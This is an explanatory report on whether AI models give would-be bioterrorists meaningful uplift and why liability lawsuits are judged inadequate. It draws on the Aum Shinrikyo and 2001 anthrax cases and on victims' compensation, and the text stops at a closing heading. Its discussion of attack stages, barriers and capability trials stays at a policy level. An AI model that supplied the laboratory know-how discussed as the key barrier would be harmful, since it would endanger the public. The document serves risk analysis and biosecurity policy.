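# Could AI Help a Small Group Cause Mass Casualties with Biology, and Why Lawsuits Alone Are Judged an Inadequate Response

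## The feared attack and the law that would follow it

A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism, or a poison produced by an organism, used deliberately to harm people. Very few people have ever had the skill to make one. AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude can now answer detailed questions in biology, and some researchers, companies and governments fear that these models will give that skill to small groups who want to cause mass casualties, meaning many deaths or serious injuries from a single event. After such an attack, survivors and bereaved families could sue, and a likely defendant is the developer, the company that trained and released the model. The strength of the evidence for this danger therefore matters, as does whether lawsuits, or the threat of them, could prevent an attack or compensate its victims.

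The evidence so far suggests that AI helps untrained people a good deal with the paper and computer side of biology, but much less with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reaches this view after reviewing the research, including a randomised trial in which AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether 153 novices completed a set of laboratory tasks. Models have improved since then. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. But a survey of opinion does not measure what the models can do, and *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (MIT Technology Review, Japanese edition, 2026) notes that quite a few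 scientists think current precautions are enough.

Most writers on the legal side want more than lawsuits. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) concludes that liability after the event is inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse, and calls for safety regulation, which requires precautions before any harm occurs. In September 2024, Ramakrishnan had argued in the Wall Street Journal that lawsuits were the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. The main dissenter is the law professor Gabriel Weil, who argues in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that liability should be the primary tool of AI governance because it works even when experts disagree about how large the risk is.

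### Who might attack, and with what

Much of the disagreement about the danger comes from people picturing different attackers. A threat model is an explicit statement of who attacks, with what resources and for what purpose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for how developers report their safety tests, gives the example of a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make one of the agents that the US government controls most tightly. If any part of that description changes, a different test becomes relevant.

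Threat models differ in the attacker and the biological agent they assume. The attacker may be a novice (a person with little or no laboratory training in biology), a trained biologist, a funded group or a state. The agent may be one already known to science, with a published literature, or a new one, which would require original research and the failed attempts that come with it.

The uplift AI gives an attacker is how much better they do at a task with AI than with only the internet and other ordinary resources. A chatbot that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to somebody who already has the textbook. Developers do not always use the same baseline, however. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether the company's Beam model helped novices more than another company's model, Kimi K3, to write a plan for producing a dangerous virus. An expert graded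 the plans, and Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift. The trial had few participants and one large outlier, so it could hardly distinguish a modest effect from none, and it involved no laboratory work.

How much AI helps an attacker depends on the skills and resources they already have. Chan and colleagues expect that a lone attacker would mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, and would still struggle with the physical work. People with some university biology may gain more than complete novices because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. A specialist gains speed and breadth more than new basic skills, while an organised group can pool its members' skills and equipment to put the information to use. A state probably gains less in relative terms because its scientists are already good, but a modest improvement to a large programme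 could matter more in absolute terms than a large improvement to a hopeless one. Insiders, who can fall into any of these categories, already have access to laboratories, so checks on who may use a model or enter a building do less to stop them.

*AI and Biological Risk*, a forecast posted on the internet forum LessWrong, estimates that AI becomes able to support novices with existing biological weapons in late 2025, experts with new ones in late 2026, and novices with new ones in early 2028. The order is plausible. The first date fits poorly with the laboratory trial, although that trial used slightly older models. As for new agents, researchers have used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria, but Chan and colleagues know of no published study that has taken an AI-designed human pathogen through to laboratory confirmation.

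*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, looks closely at one kind of attack, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. It judges such attacks very unlikely for now because of three technical barriers, which future AI might erode. The finding does not cover anthrax or state programmes, which GovAI leaves for separate analysis.

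Sources differ on the size of the disaster as much as they do on the attacker. The laws and bills on the subject set the threshold at 50 or 100 people killed or seriously hurt. An August 2026 report by RAND, an American policy institute, covers only events at least roughly ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). An attacker who could kill or seriously hurt 100 people might be far from able to cause a disaster on that scale.

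### From intent to release

Any attack requires somebody to form the intent, gain the knowledge, obtain the materials, do the laboratory work and release the biological agent. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides the path to an attack into planning stages and physical stages, and treats each stage as a chance to intervene.

AI plausibly matters most at the knowledge stage. Relevant information may already be public, but according to the October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, AI systems can make it more detailed, more accessible and better suited to the person asking. AI could also affect intent. ScholarPeer reports that the RAND analysts count motivation among the barriers AI might lower, and a person who comes to believe an attack is feasible may be more willing to try. At the materials stage, much depends on whether companies that make DNA to order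 check what customers want it for. Harvard's Belfer Center points out that US screening requirements do not bind the whole private market.

Opinions differ on how much of a barrier laboratory work still is. Work with real biological material, in a wet lab, draws on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Chan and colleagues still regard the need for this skill as a substantial barrier, though they cite one analysis that calls the barrier overstated. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues that AI models are making parts of expert judgment easy to get on demand, including the judgment needed to work out why an experiment failed. Automation could also weaken the barrier, since AI systems have already run laboratory robots through routine procedures in published demonstrations. Releasing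 a biological agent is also a physical act, which a chatbot can at most help to plan.

Because an attacker must pass every stage, the chances multiply. In an invented example, someone who has decided to attack has a one-in-two chance of passing each of the four remaining stages, so the chance of passing all four is one in 16. If AI made the knowledge stage certain, the chance would rise to one in eight. If the chance of success in the laboratory were instead one in 100, the same help would raise the total from one in 800 to one in 400. The risk doubles in both cases, but in the second it remains small until something changes in the laboratory. This is why a large gain on written tests and a small gain in a wet lab can both be real, and why the wet-lab result deserves more weight. The overall risk also depends on how many people try, and a cheap tool available to many people could raise that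 number.

A barrier that halves an attacker's chance of success at any one stage also halves the chance that the whole attack succeeds, whether or not the attacker uses AI. CSET's *AI and Biorisk* warns that focusing only on AI may draw effort away from older gaps in biosecurity.

### Why contagion changes the scale

Unlike a bombing or a shooting, an attack with a contagious disease can cause growing harm after the attacker has died or gone to prison. Epidemiologists describe this growth with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. If R stays at 2, one case leads to two, then four, and the tenth round of infection alone adds 1,024. If R stays at one half, each case leads on average to one more in total before the chain dies out. The final toll therefore depends less on how much material the attacker had than on the disease and how quickly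 people respond.

When a weapon is contagious, the harm it does is no longer tied to the attacker's means in the usual way. Defense can also cost more than attack. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites an estimate that developing a new virus might cost about $100,000 and a vaccine against it more than $1 billion. Contagion can restrain some attackers, since a state has to consider that the disease may spread back to its own population. But anthrax hardly ever passes from person to person, and toxins never do, so the harm from an attack with either is limited by the amount released and the number of people exposed. That makes the figure of 50 or 100 casualties the more realistic measure for such attacks.

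### How a lawsuit would work

Tort liability is the duty to pay for harm done to others, which victims enforce through private lawsuits. In the United States it comes mostly from court decisions and differs somewhat from state to state. The usual claim is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The person suing must show that the defendant had a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damages. For example, if a man used a chatbot to prepare an attack, the family of someone killed in it might sue the chatbot's developer.

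The family must first show that the developer owed them a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions for others' safety. They can have a claim even though they never used the product, because the general duty extends to everyone an activity foreseeably puts at risk. The attacker's own crime is a greater obstacle. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that courts tend not to hold a defendant liable when a third party's misuse was unforeseeable. Developers would find it hard to argue that it was, since many have publicly acknowledged the danger. Even so, courts have sometimes protected gun makers from suits over clearly foreseeable misuse, and states could differ in how they treat AI developers.

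Breach means that the developer fell short of reasonable care. A jury might consider whether the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities and installed safeguards, and whether its rivals did more. Courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, and violating a safety statute may be enough to prove breach.

Causation could be the hardest element for the family to prove. They must show that the attack would probably not have happened without the developer's carelessness, which depends on how much uplift the chatbot gave. If four of every 100 determined attackers would succeed with the internet alone, and six with the chatbot as well, then only two of the six successes are due to the chatbot. The chance that it made the difference in a given successful attack is therefore one in three, and a civil court requires more than one in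 two. To meet that standard on statistics alone, the family would have to show that the chatbot more than doubled the success rate. Chat records could also prove causation if they showed, for example, that the attacker was stuck until the model answered. But the developer may have no such records for an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, run and alter.

Damages are the losses that the court values in money, such as medical costs, lost income and the death itself. If the developer was recklessly indifferent to other people's safety, a jury may also award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish or deter.

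Strict liability removes the question of breach. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the standard examples: a person who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger pays for the resulting injuries even after taking every reasonable precaution. A developer that tested its model thoroughly and installed good safeguards could win the family's case under negligence, but would lose under strict liability if the family proved causation. At present only negligence clearly applies to AI developers, as Ramakrishnan notes. Courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and they have generally refused to apply strict liability to those who only sell a dangerous thing that someone else misuses.

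### Whom the threat of a suit could deter

The family could also sue the attacker, and would have a much simpler case, but the suit would have almost no deterrent effect. Mass murder already carries the heaviest criminal penalties, and a person who accepts life in prison, or expects to die, has no reason to fear a civil judgment. Most lone attackers would also be unable to pay the full damages a court could order. According to ScholarPeer's account of the RAND analysis, groups driven by ideology are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter. State programmes are hard to disrupt but fairly easy to deter, because states fear how other governments would respond. A claim for damages adds little to that fear.

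A developer is a more promising target for a lawsuit because it has assets, a known address, and a wish to stay in business. Weil adds that the market puts little pressure on it to protect strangers, because victims of an attack, unlike users harmed by a product, may never have been customers who could take their money elsewhere. The prospect of paying these victims gives the company a reason to test its models, restrict dangerous answers, and guard the model's files against theft. If the model is open-weight, the developer has to take most of these precautions before release, because afterwards it cannot see or control what people do with the model. The incentive to take precautions weakens once the possible damages exceed everything the company owns, which is the core of the economic case against relying on lawsuits.

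Suing a developer can hinder an attacker only indirectly, by removing help the developer's model would otherwise have given. It cannot stop people who work without AI, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did in the 1990s and the sender of the anthrax letters did in 2001.

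## Aum Shinrikyo: a rich group that failed with biology, and what its victims recovered

Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive biological weapons programme of any known group outside a government but, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody with it. The group then turned to a chemical weapon and killed more than 20 people in two attacks. Because so few other groups have tried anything similar, estimates of what a small group could do rely heavily on this case. It also provides a thirty-year record of how much victims can collect from their attackers.

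Chizuo Matsumoto, who later took the name Shoko Asahara, founded Aum as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 11,400 members, 35 facilities and 20 businesses, according to *オウム真理教 特別企画*, a special report on the group by Japan's Ministry of Justice. Asahara predicted an apocalypse and eventually taught that Aum should bring it about. Aum turned to weapons of mass killing after the 1990 parliamentary election, in which it spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. By then members had murdered a lawyer who represented followers' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son.

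Japanese investigators concentrated on the chemical weapons, which had killed people, and paid much less attention to the biological ones. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) filled much of that gap with interviews of the group's former leaders. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. Bleek reviews its findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, but he worked on the early stages of the research, so he is not a complete outsider.

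### From failed biological attacks to sarin

In 1990 Aum tried to make botulinum toxin, a poison produced by a bacterium, and sprayed the result from trucks near government buildings, an airport and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill and the authorities noticed nothing. Later that year police arrested three of the leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The group expected a raid to follow and dismantled its weapons facilities. It resumed in 1992 with anthrax, and in 1993 it released material from the roof of its building in Tokyo and later from a truck. Again there were no known human casualties. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, a paper on an earlier American case, counts ten failed biological attempts by Aum.

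Neighbours noticed the release from the roof. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* records 41 complaints about a foul smell on one day and 118 on the next. Officials asked to inspect the building, but Aum members refused, and the officials found no obvious danger to health outside it. Bleek adds that police collected samples at the time but that nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. The neighbours could therefore complain only of a bad smell, because they had no way of knowing that they had been the target of an attempted mass killing.

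Aum had more success with a chemical weapon, the man-made nerve agent sarin. In June 1994 members released it in Matsumoto, killing eight people and injuring about 140. On 20 March 1995 they released it on five Tokyo subway trains, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,800, by the ministry's count. A fourteenth victim of the Tokyo attack died of its after-effects in March 2020.

### Whether better advice would have helped

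Aum's biological programme went wrong in several ways. Its head had studied veterinary medicine and virology but had little practical experience with bacteria. The group began producing material in bulk before establishing that it was harmful, which it probably never was. Asahara's whims set the priorities, and members tended to lose interest in a project when it became technically difficult. Secrecy also hampered the work. Aum avoided ordinary suppliers because it feared police would trace an order. Only about a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks, and the other members who helped did not always know what they were contributing to.

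Danzig attributes Aum's failure with biology mainly to a lack of practical skill. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying at the study's launch that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," whereas a properly trained person can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe. The best evidence for this view is that the same leader, with the same money and need for secrecy, failed with biology but succeeded with sarin, so bad management cannot be the whole explanation. If Aum failed for lack of know-how, an AI model that could supply it might have made some of its biological attempts deadly.

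The difference between the two sciences may not be so clear. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* cites research arguing that tacit knowledge matters in every science, and even in using a bread machine. If that is right, Aum's chemists also had to learn things that were not in the documents, and they managed it. A patient group might then do the same in biology, with or without AI.

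Other evidence suggests that more information would not have been enough. Aum had a well-equipped laboratory and an extensive scientific library, but *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* stresses that it caused no disease after repeated attempts. The supposed toxin had no effect in Aum's own animal tests, and the group sprayed the liquid anyway. A chatbot could have told the group that the test meant failure, but the group had already seen the result. Bleek also thinks that if Aum had solved one problem, another would probably have stopped it.

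A capable AI model could help with more than one problem, however, and might in particular have made it easier for Aum to keep its plot secret. Aum could not consult an outside specialist without the risk that the specialist would go to the police. A chatbot can give advice without anyone else joining the plot, although the company that runs it may notice the conversation unless the model is open-weight. Even so, somebody in Aum would have had to accept the advice, slow down, and carry it out by hand. Laboratory trials are needed to show how far AI can help untrained people with that manual work, because a case from the 1990s cannot settle the question.

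Danzig and Bleek wrote about terrorism long before modern chatbots, so any lesson about AI is an inference from one very unusual group. On balance, the case is good evidence that know-how was a serious barrier, and weaker evidence that AI would have supplied enough of it. Aum's failure is also less reassuring than it first appears. Bleek attributes it as much to the group's bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that later groups may be less inept. Aum also kept trying after each failure. Asahara himself concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like Aum waste their time.

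### What the victims received

Aum was a better target for a lawsuit than most attackers would be, because it had land, businesses and bank accounts. It was still what lawyers call judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the full damages. The Tokyo District Court declared it bankrupt in March 1996. The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Aum Victims Seek Govt Help as Aleph Compensation Stalls* (2025) reports that it then owed about ¥3.8 billion, or roughly $25 million at 2025 exchange rates, to about 1,200 victims of the subway attack and its other crimes.

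Even putting Aum into bankruptcy took help from the state. In November 2025, Yuji Nakamura, a lawyer for the victims, described the process to the Public Security Intelligence Agency, the government body that monitors Aum's successors. Aum began hiding assets around June 1995 and held some of its property in the names of senior members, so the lawyers had to search land registers and bank accounts to show that its debts exceeded its assets. Bereaved families in four cases put up ¥1 million each towards the costs of the proceedings. The government also filed a petition and put up about ¥100 million. Nakamura doubts that the case could have gone smoothly without that money. The court-appointed trustee, Saburo Abe, then had trouble finding an office because landlords were afraid of a sarin attack.

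The first payments came in October 1998. About ¥960 million was available, around a fifth of what the claimants were seeking, and The Japan Times' *960 million yen ready for Aum claimants* (1998) gives the average payment as about ¥720,000. The state gave up its own claim of more than ¥400 million so that the victims would get more. But The Japan Times' *Last payments set for victims of Aum* (1998) reported that families of people killed in the subway attack were due about ¥28.5 million, when they had sought ¥126 million.

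When Abe announced the end of the bankruptcy in March 2008, the total had risen to ¥1.5 billion, about 40% of the ¥3.8 billion. Abe told reporters, "We must ask for assistance from the government from this point on," according to *Aum's bankruptcy proceedings to end 13 years on*, a news report from that month reposted by the Cult Education Institute.

That 40% probably overstates the share of losses that victims recovered. More than 6,000 people were victims of Aum's crimes, and Nakamura believes that most of them filed no claim because they were afraid of the group. If the other 4,800 had claimed, and their losses had averaged half those of the people who did, the total would have been about ¥11.4 billion, and the same ¥1.5 billion would have covered only 13% of it. In *意見書*, an opinion submitted to the Ministry of Justice, Nakamura (2012) proposed letting prosecutors freeze an attacker's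 assets and sue on victims' behalf, so that victims would not have to reveal their names and addresses to the attacker.

All of Aum's crimes together killed fewer than 30 people, and the subway attack, which caused most of the injuries, killed 14. An attack that killed hundreds of people would produce far larger compensation claims, and a lone attacker would have far fewer assets to seize than Aum did.

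The victims had been asking the state for compensation for some years before Parliament passed a relief law in 2008. Shizue Takahashi, whose husband died in the subway attack, called for a public scheme in 2004 because Aum was bankrupt, the security news site OODA Loop (2004) reported. The law (Aichi Prefecture, *オウム真理教犯罪被害者等を救済するための給付金の支給に関する法律*) bases the payments on the scale of the harm and on the attackers' aim of destroying the country's system of government. It also presents helping the victims as a way to show where Japan stands in the fight against terrorism.

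ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing, survivors and victims' families still* reports that the state provided about ¥3 billion under this law for more than 6,000 survivors and bereaved families. The average is less than ¥500,000 a person, which is little for anyone with lasting injuries. But the scheme reached about five times as many people as the bankruptcy did, and it was much quicker once it existed. Fukuoka Prefectural Police's *審査基準* (2008), a set of rules for handling applications, sets a standard limit of 90 days for a decision. The delay came earlier, because the state did not create the scheme until 13 years after the attack, whereas some countries arrange compensation for nuclear accidents in advance.

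For many survivors, the harm has outlasted these payments. In a survey at the end of 2025, 26% of the survivors who replied still had symptoms that appeared to be post-traumatic stress disorder, according to NHK World's *Survey* (2026). Only 323 of the 1,058 people contacted replied, so the share among all survivors could be higher or lower.

### Collecting from Aum's successors

Aum survived its bankruptcy and renamed itself Aleph in 2000. That July it apologised and agreed to pay victims about ¥900 million by 2005. It paid part of the money and then claimed to have nothing left, according to The Japan Times' *Tokyo court orders Aum Shinrikyo cult successor Aleph to pay ¥1 billion* (2019). In the Public Security Intelligence Agency interview, Nakamura recalls that about ten years ago Aleph offered ¥300 million at once and the rest in instalments of ¥50 million. Aleph withdrew the offer while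 the victims' lawyers were still discussing whether ten years was too long to wait for the full amount.

Mediation broke down in January 2018, and the victims' support organisation sued the next month. It won in the Tokyo District Court in April 2019, and the Supreme Court finalised the debt of about ¥1.025 billion in November 2020. Nakamura estimates that this debt is the remaining roughly 30% of the original claims. The bankruptcy had covered about 40%, and state benefits and other payments about 30%.

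Winning in court has brought in very little money. The organisation seized about ¥31 million in January 2020, and the ministry says Aleph stopped reporting the assets of the businesses it controls the following month. By November 2025 the organisation had recovered about ¥50 million in all, less than 5% of the judgment. The money may well exist, since the Public Security Intelligence Agency estimated in 2023 that Aleph had left about ¥700 million out of its reports to the government, enough to pay more than two thirds of the debt. But the judgment is against Aleph itself, and the organisation cannot simply take property that a connected company owns on paper.

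On 4 November 2025 the organisation filed two more lawsuits to get around this. In one, it asks a court to recognise that a building registered to a connected company belongs to Aleph's members. In the other, it seeks to reverse Aleph's transfer of a ¥220 million claim to another connected company. Victims' families have also asked the government to buy the outstanding claims, pay the victims immediately, and then seek the money from Aleph.

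In 2026 police found tens of millions of yen in cash at the home of Asahara's wife and second son (The Tokyo Reporter, *Police seize tens of millions of yen in raid on home*, 2026). That September the government imposed its eighth set of temporary restrictions on Aleph for incomplete reporting. The group may not accept donations or use premises covered by the order for six months, according to the Public Security Examination Commission's statement announcing the decision, *談話* (2026). None of this pays the victims, who would still have to trace any hidden money and persuade a court that it belongs to Aleph.

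## The 2001 anthrax letters: a suspected insider and an eight-year lawsuit

Six years after the Tokyo subway attack, someone in the United States killed five people with anthrax, the disease that Aum had tried and failed to spread. The attacker mailed a handful of envelopes containing the spores to media companies in Florida and New York and to two senators in Washington. The FBI eventually blamed a scientist at a US Army laboratory. The widow of the first person to die sued the government for failing to keep its anthrax secure. Her case differs from those against Aum because the government could certainly pay, and because she accused it of carelessness that let someone else commit murder. A suit against an AI developer after a biological attack would take much the same form.

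### Five deaths and a long clean-up

Between 4 October and 20 November 2001, investigators identified 22 cases of anthrax. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* records that 11 people had inhaled the spores and 11 had caught the disease through the skin. All five people who died had inhaled the spores. Twenty of the 22 had handled mail or been exposed to a workplace that received or processed contaminated mail, so the danger extended well beyond the addressees.

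At least four of the letters passed through one sorting centre near Trenton, New Jersey. *Epidemiologic Investigations of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, New Jersey, 2001* (Greene, Reefhuis and colleagues, 2002) reports that officials closed the centre after a postal worker fell ill, and that 57 of 137 samples from the building then tested positive. Five of the 50 local post offices also had spores. Yet only about two of the 170 employees present when the letters went through on 9 October developed anthrax.

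The clean-up took several years. Spores had reached 23 facilities, and decontamination alone cost more than $290 million, according to *Effect of inoculation method on the determination of decontamination efficacy*. *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Methyl Bromide* puts the whole environmental clean-up at about $320 million, which leaves out medical care, lost work, the criminal investigation and the deaths. *Infectious bacteria as biological warfare agents* adds that a wave of copycat hoaxes overwhelmed the laboratories testing suspicious powder.

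The attack killed or sickened 22 people, well below the thresholds of 50 or 100 casualties in the AI laws and bills.

### The case against Bruce Ivins

The FBI spent years investigating the wrong man, former Army scientist Steven Hatfill, who sued over the disclosure of information about him. In June 2008 the government agreed to pay Hatfill and his lawyers $2.825 million and to buy him an annuity of $150,000 a year, as Roehrkasse (2008) announced in *Statement of Brian Roehrkasse, Director of Public Affairs*. The Associated Press (2011) gives the total as $5.8 million.

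Suspicion had by then moved to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had studied anthrax for more than 25 years at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins killed himself in the summer of 2008 as prosecutors prepared to indict him. The Justice Department named him as the attacker on 6 August, and in February 2010 it closed the investigation, concluding that he had "acted alone". He had denied involvement, and no criminal court ever tested the evidence.

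Part of that evidence was genetic analysis that traced the spores to a single batch Ivins had created and maintained, according to the official summary quoted in Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010). Tracing the batch did not establish who had used the spores, however. PBS's *Government Settles Anthrax Suit for $2.5 million* reports that as many as 219 people had access to spores from his flask, and describes the FBI's case against him as circumstantial.

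Even the link to the flask is less firm than the summary suggests. In February 2011, the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* announced the findings of an expert committee that had reviewed the FBI's methods. The genetic analysis "did not definitively demonstrate" that the spores came from Ivins's laboratory, according to UPI's *Report examines FBI anthrax investigation* (2011). The committee reviewed only the science, so its finding does not clear Ivins. But the case against him now depends heavily on the other evidence, which he never had the chance to answer at a trial.

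For threat models, the attacker's name matters less than the attacker's access. A colleague of Ivins, or someone at another laboratory that held spores from the same batch, would still have been an insider. The attacker might not have been an insider only if the spores came from another source, which the committee could not rule out, The Washington Times (2011) reported.

### More harm than Aum, with far fewer resources

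If the FBI is right, one employee, Ivins, did more harm with a biological weapon than Aum, which had thousands of members, its own laboratory and several years to experiment. Ivins already had a deadly strain and decades of practice in growing it, and he could work with it without arousing suspicion because that was his job. He had little trouble with knowledge, materials or basic laboratory skill, the stages between intent and release that stopped or slowed Aum.

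Together the two cases suggest that money is a poor substitute for training and access. They don't show whether training or access matters more, because Ivins had both. The distinction is important for AI because a model might pass on some of an expert's knowledge but cannot supply the bacteria. If the 2001 attack depended mainly on access, better chatbots would add few potential attackers of this kind, and laboratories could do more good by vetting their staff, which *Infectious bacteria as biological warfare agents* recommends. If it depended mainly on skill, AI could increase the number of potential attackers.

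Ivins would have needed little help from a chatbot to prepare anthrax. Researchers have begun to test whether current models give trained biologists useful help with less familiar work. The toll of the letters is a poor guide to what an insider could do with a contagious virus, because the harm from the anthrax stopped once officials had found the contaminated buildings and treated those exposed.

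### The widow's claim and the defence

Robert Stevens, a 63-year-old photo editor at a tabloid publisher in Boca Raton, Florida, died on 5 October 2001. His widow, Maureen Stevens, sued the United States for more than $50 million on 2 December 2003, according to the U.S. government's *Defendant United States' Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Subject-Matter Jurisdiction* (2011). She also sued the Battelle Memorial Institute, a private research organisation that worked with anthrax. She alleged that both had kept the bacteria carelessly, and that samples had been missing from Fort Detrick as early as 1992. Nobody had yet named Ivins, so her complaint did not identify who had taken the anthrax or whether that person worked for the government.

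Suing the federal government is harder than suing a company because, under sovereign immunity, people can sue the government only where Congress has given permission. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many negligence claims but not strict liability claims, which don't require proof of carelessness. Growing anthrax seems like the kind of activity strict liability would cover, as it covers blasting with dynamite, but Stevens had to concede that the Act ruled it out and prove carelessness instead.

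The government replied that it owed no duty to a stranger murdered by an unidentified criminal. American law generally does not require anyone to control a third person's conduct unless they have a special relationship with that person or the victim, such as a parent's with a child. The government argued that Fort Detrick had no such relationship with the victim, a photo editor in Florida. Battelle made the same argument and added that Stevens could not show proximate cause, a close enough connection between the carelessness and the death. Defendants often argue that someone else's deliberate crime breaks that connection. Both defendants also relied on a case in which a Florida court had refused to hold a handgun distributor liable after a student shot a teacher.

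Stevens answered that she was blaming the laboratories for failing to properly lock up something extremely dangerous that they had chosen to keep, not for failing to stop a murderer. In April 2005 the trial judge, Daniel Hurley, agreed that this was a valid claim, although he found no American precedent for applying such a rule to bioterrorism. He allowed the government to appeal immediately.

The federal appeals court could not find an answer in Florida law, which governed the case because Stevens had died in the state. Kravitch (2007), in *Maureen Stevens versus Battelle Memorial Institute*, illustrated the difficulty with a gun shop owner who keeps leaving the door unlocked at night, knowing that thieves have taken guns before. If one of the stolen guns killed somebody, it was unclear whether the owner would escape liability simply because he had no relationship with the thief or the victim.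 In June 2007 the court referred the question to the Florida Supreme Court.

### Florida recognises a duty to the public

On 30 October 2008 the Florida Supreme Court ruled four to one that a laboratory handling such materials owes the general public reasonable care to prevent their "unauthorized interception and dissemination". Anstead (2008), in *United States of America, Et Al. v. Maureen Stevens, Etc*, based the decision on the principle in Florida negligence law that people who create a foreseeable risk to others must take care to control it, with more care required for greater risks. The majority considered the risk from anthrax almost unparalleled and noted that people can hardly protect themselves once it is loose.

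The defendants had portrayed the case as a failure to act because the law punishes people much less readily for not helping than for causing harm. The majority disagreed, reasoning that the laboratories had created a new danger by working with anthrax and allegedly failing to secure it, so they still had a duty despite the criminal's involvement.

Justice Wells, the lone dissenter, thought the majority had applied the wrong branch of law. In his view, exceptionally dangerous activities were governed by Florida's strict liability rules, which protect only people the operator should recognise as likely to be harmed, not the public at large. He also objected to adapting state law to fit a federal statute that excluded strict liability.

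The decision gives some support to people who sue AI companies over crimes committed by users, because a developer also chooses to create the product that allegedly made the crime possible. But it binds only Florida's courts, and a court might well see an AI model as less dangerous than a flask of anthrax. The majority said only that Stevens's allegations were enough to "open the courthouse doors". The Eleventh Circuit's *Maureen Stevens versus Battelle Memorial Institute* (2009) returned the case to Judge Hurley that March, more than five years after Stevens had filed it. She still had to prove that the laboratories had been careless and that their carelessness had caused her husband's death.

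### How naming the culprit helped the defence

Stevens's lawyer, Richard Schuler, had always called the attack an inside job, and the accusation against Ivins seemed to prove him right. But it also gave the government a stronger defence. The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise from an assault or battery by a federal employee. In its motion of 15 July 2011, the U.S. government argued that this exclusion also covers carelessness in hiring or supervising the attacker. Under this argument, if Ivins had murdered Stevens, the government was immune even if, as a psychiatrist hired by the family believed, Ivins was unfit to work with such weapons and the Army was negligent in employing him.

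The family could avoid this problem by arguing that somebody else might have sent the letters. In April 2011 it withdrew its formal 2009 agreement that Ivins was probably responsible. The government then argued that if Ivins was not the sender, there was no proof of causation. Fort Detrick had lawfully sent anthrax from the same batch to private laboratories, including Battelle's, so an unknown attacker might have obtained it there without any government carelessness.

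An AI company has no sovereign immunity, but it could use a version of the causation argument by claiming that the attacker might have got the same help from a rival's model or a textbook.

The government's defence also undercut the FBI's criminal case against Ivins. That summer the government's civil lawyers told the court that his containment laboratory lacked the specialised equipment needed to make the powder. PBS reports that they soon filed ten corrections. ProPublica's *Justice Department Retracts Court Filings That Undercut FBI's Anthrax Case* explains that the lawyers, trying to limit the government's liability, had seemed to suggest that somebody could have prepared the anthrax elsewhere.

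### The settlement

The two sides told the court on 27 October 2011 that they had reached a tentative settlement, before Judge Hurley had ruled on the motion. The suit had lasted almost eight years, and Robert Stevens had died ten years earlier. By July, the United States was the only defendant still named in the case. The court papers, made public on 29 November, set the payment at $2.5 million. The lawyers could take up to $625,000 of that, leaving at least $1.875 million for Maureen Stevens and her three children before other expenses. Schuler told the Associated Press that he had expected to win at trial but that the family would then have faced years of appeals.

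The $2.5 million payment was about 5% of what the family had asked for, less than half of what Hatfill received for being wrongly suspected, and less than 1% of the $320 million clean-up cost. A laboratory that expected to pay $2.5 million after an attack costing more than $320 million would have far too little financial reason to spend money on security. The comparison with the clean-up does not show that the family got too little, because a wrongful death suit is not meant to recover the cost of cleaning post offices.

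Other victims had less success in court. PBS describes the Stevens case as having progressed further than any other suit on behalf of the 22 people made ill. Employees at a Washington postal facility where two workers died also sued, but a judge ruled in 2004 that the Postal Service was immune, according to The New York Sun's *Anthrax Suspect's Suicide May Help Lawsuit Against U.S*. If the government had paid $2.5 million for each of the five deaths, the total would have been $12.5 million, about 4% of the clean-up bill.

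The settlement also left open whether the Army had been careless. The government expressly denied fault, and no court ruled on the question. Schuler told the ABA Journal (*US Settles Suit with Anthrax Victim's Family for $2.5 Million*) that the evidence showed minimal vetting of scientists, weak security and haphazard records of what the laboratory held. He was not a neutral witness, and the public had little chance to check his claims because the settlement required the family's lawyers to return or destroy the sensitive documents they had obtained.

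## A laboratory trial with 153 novices

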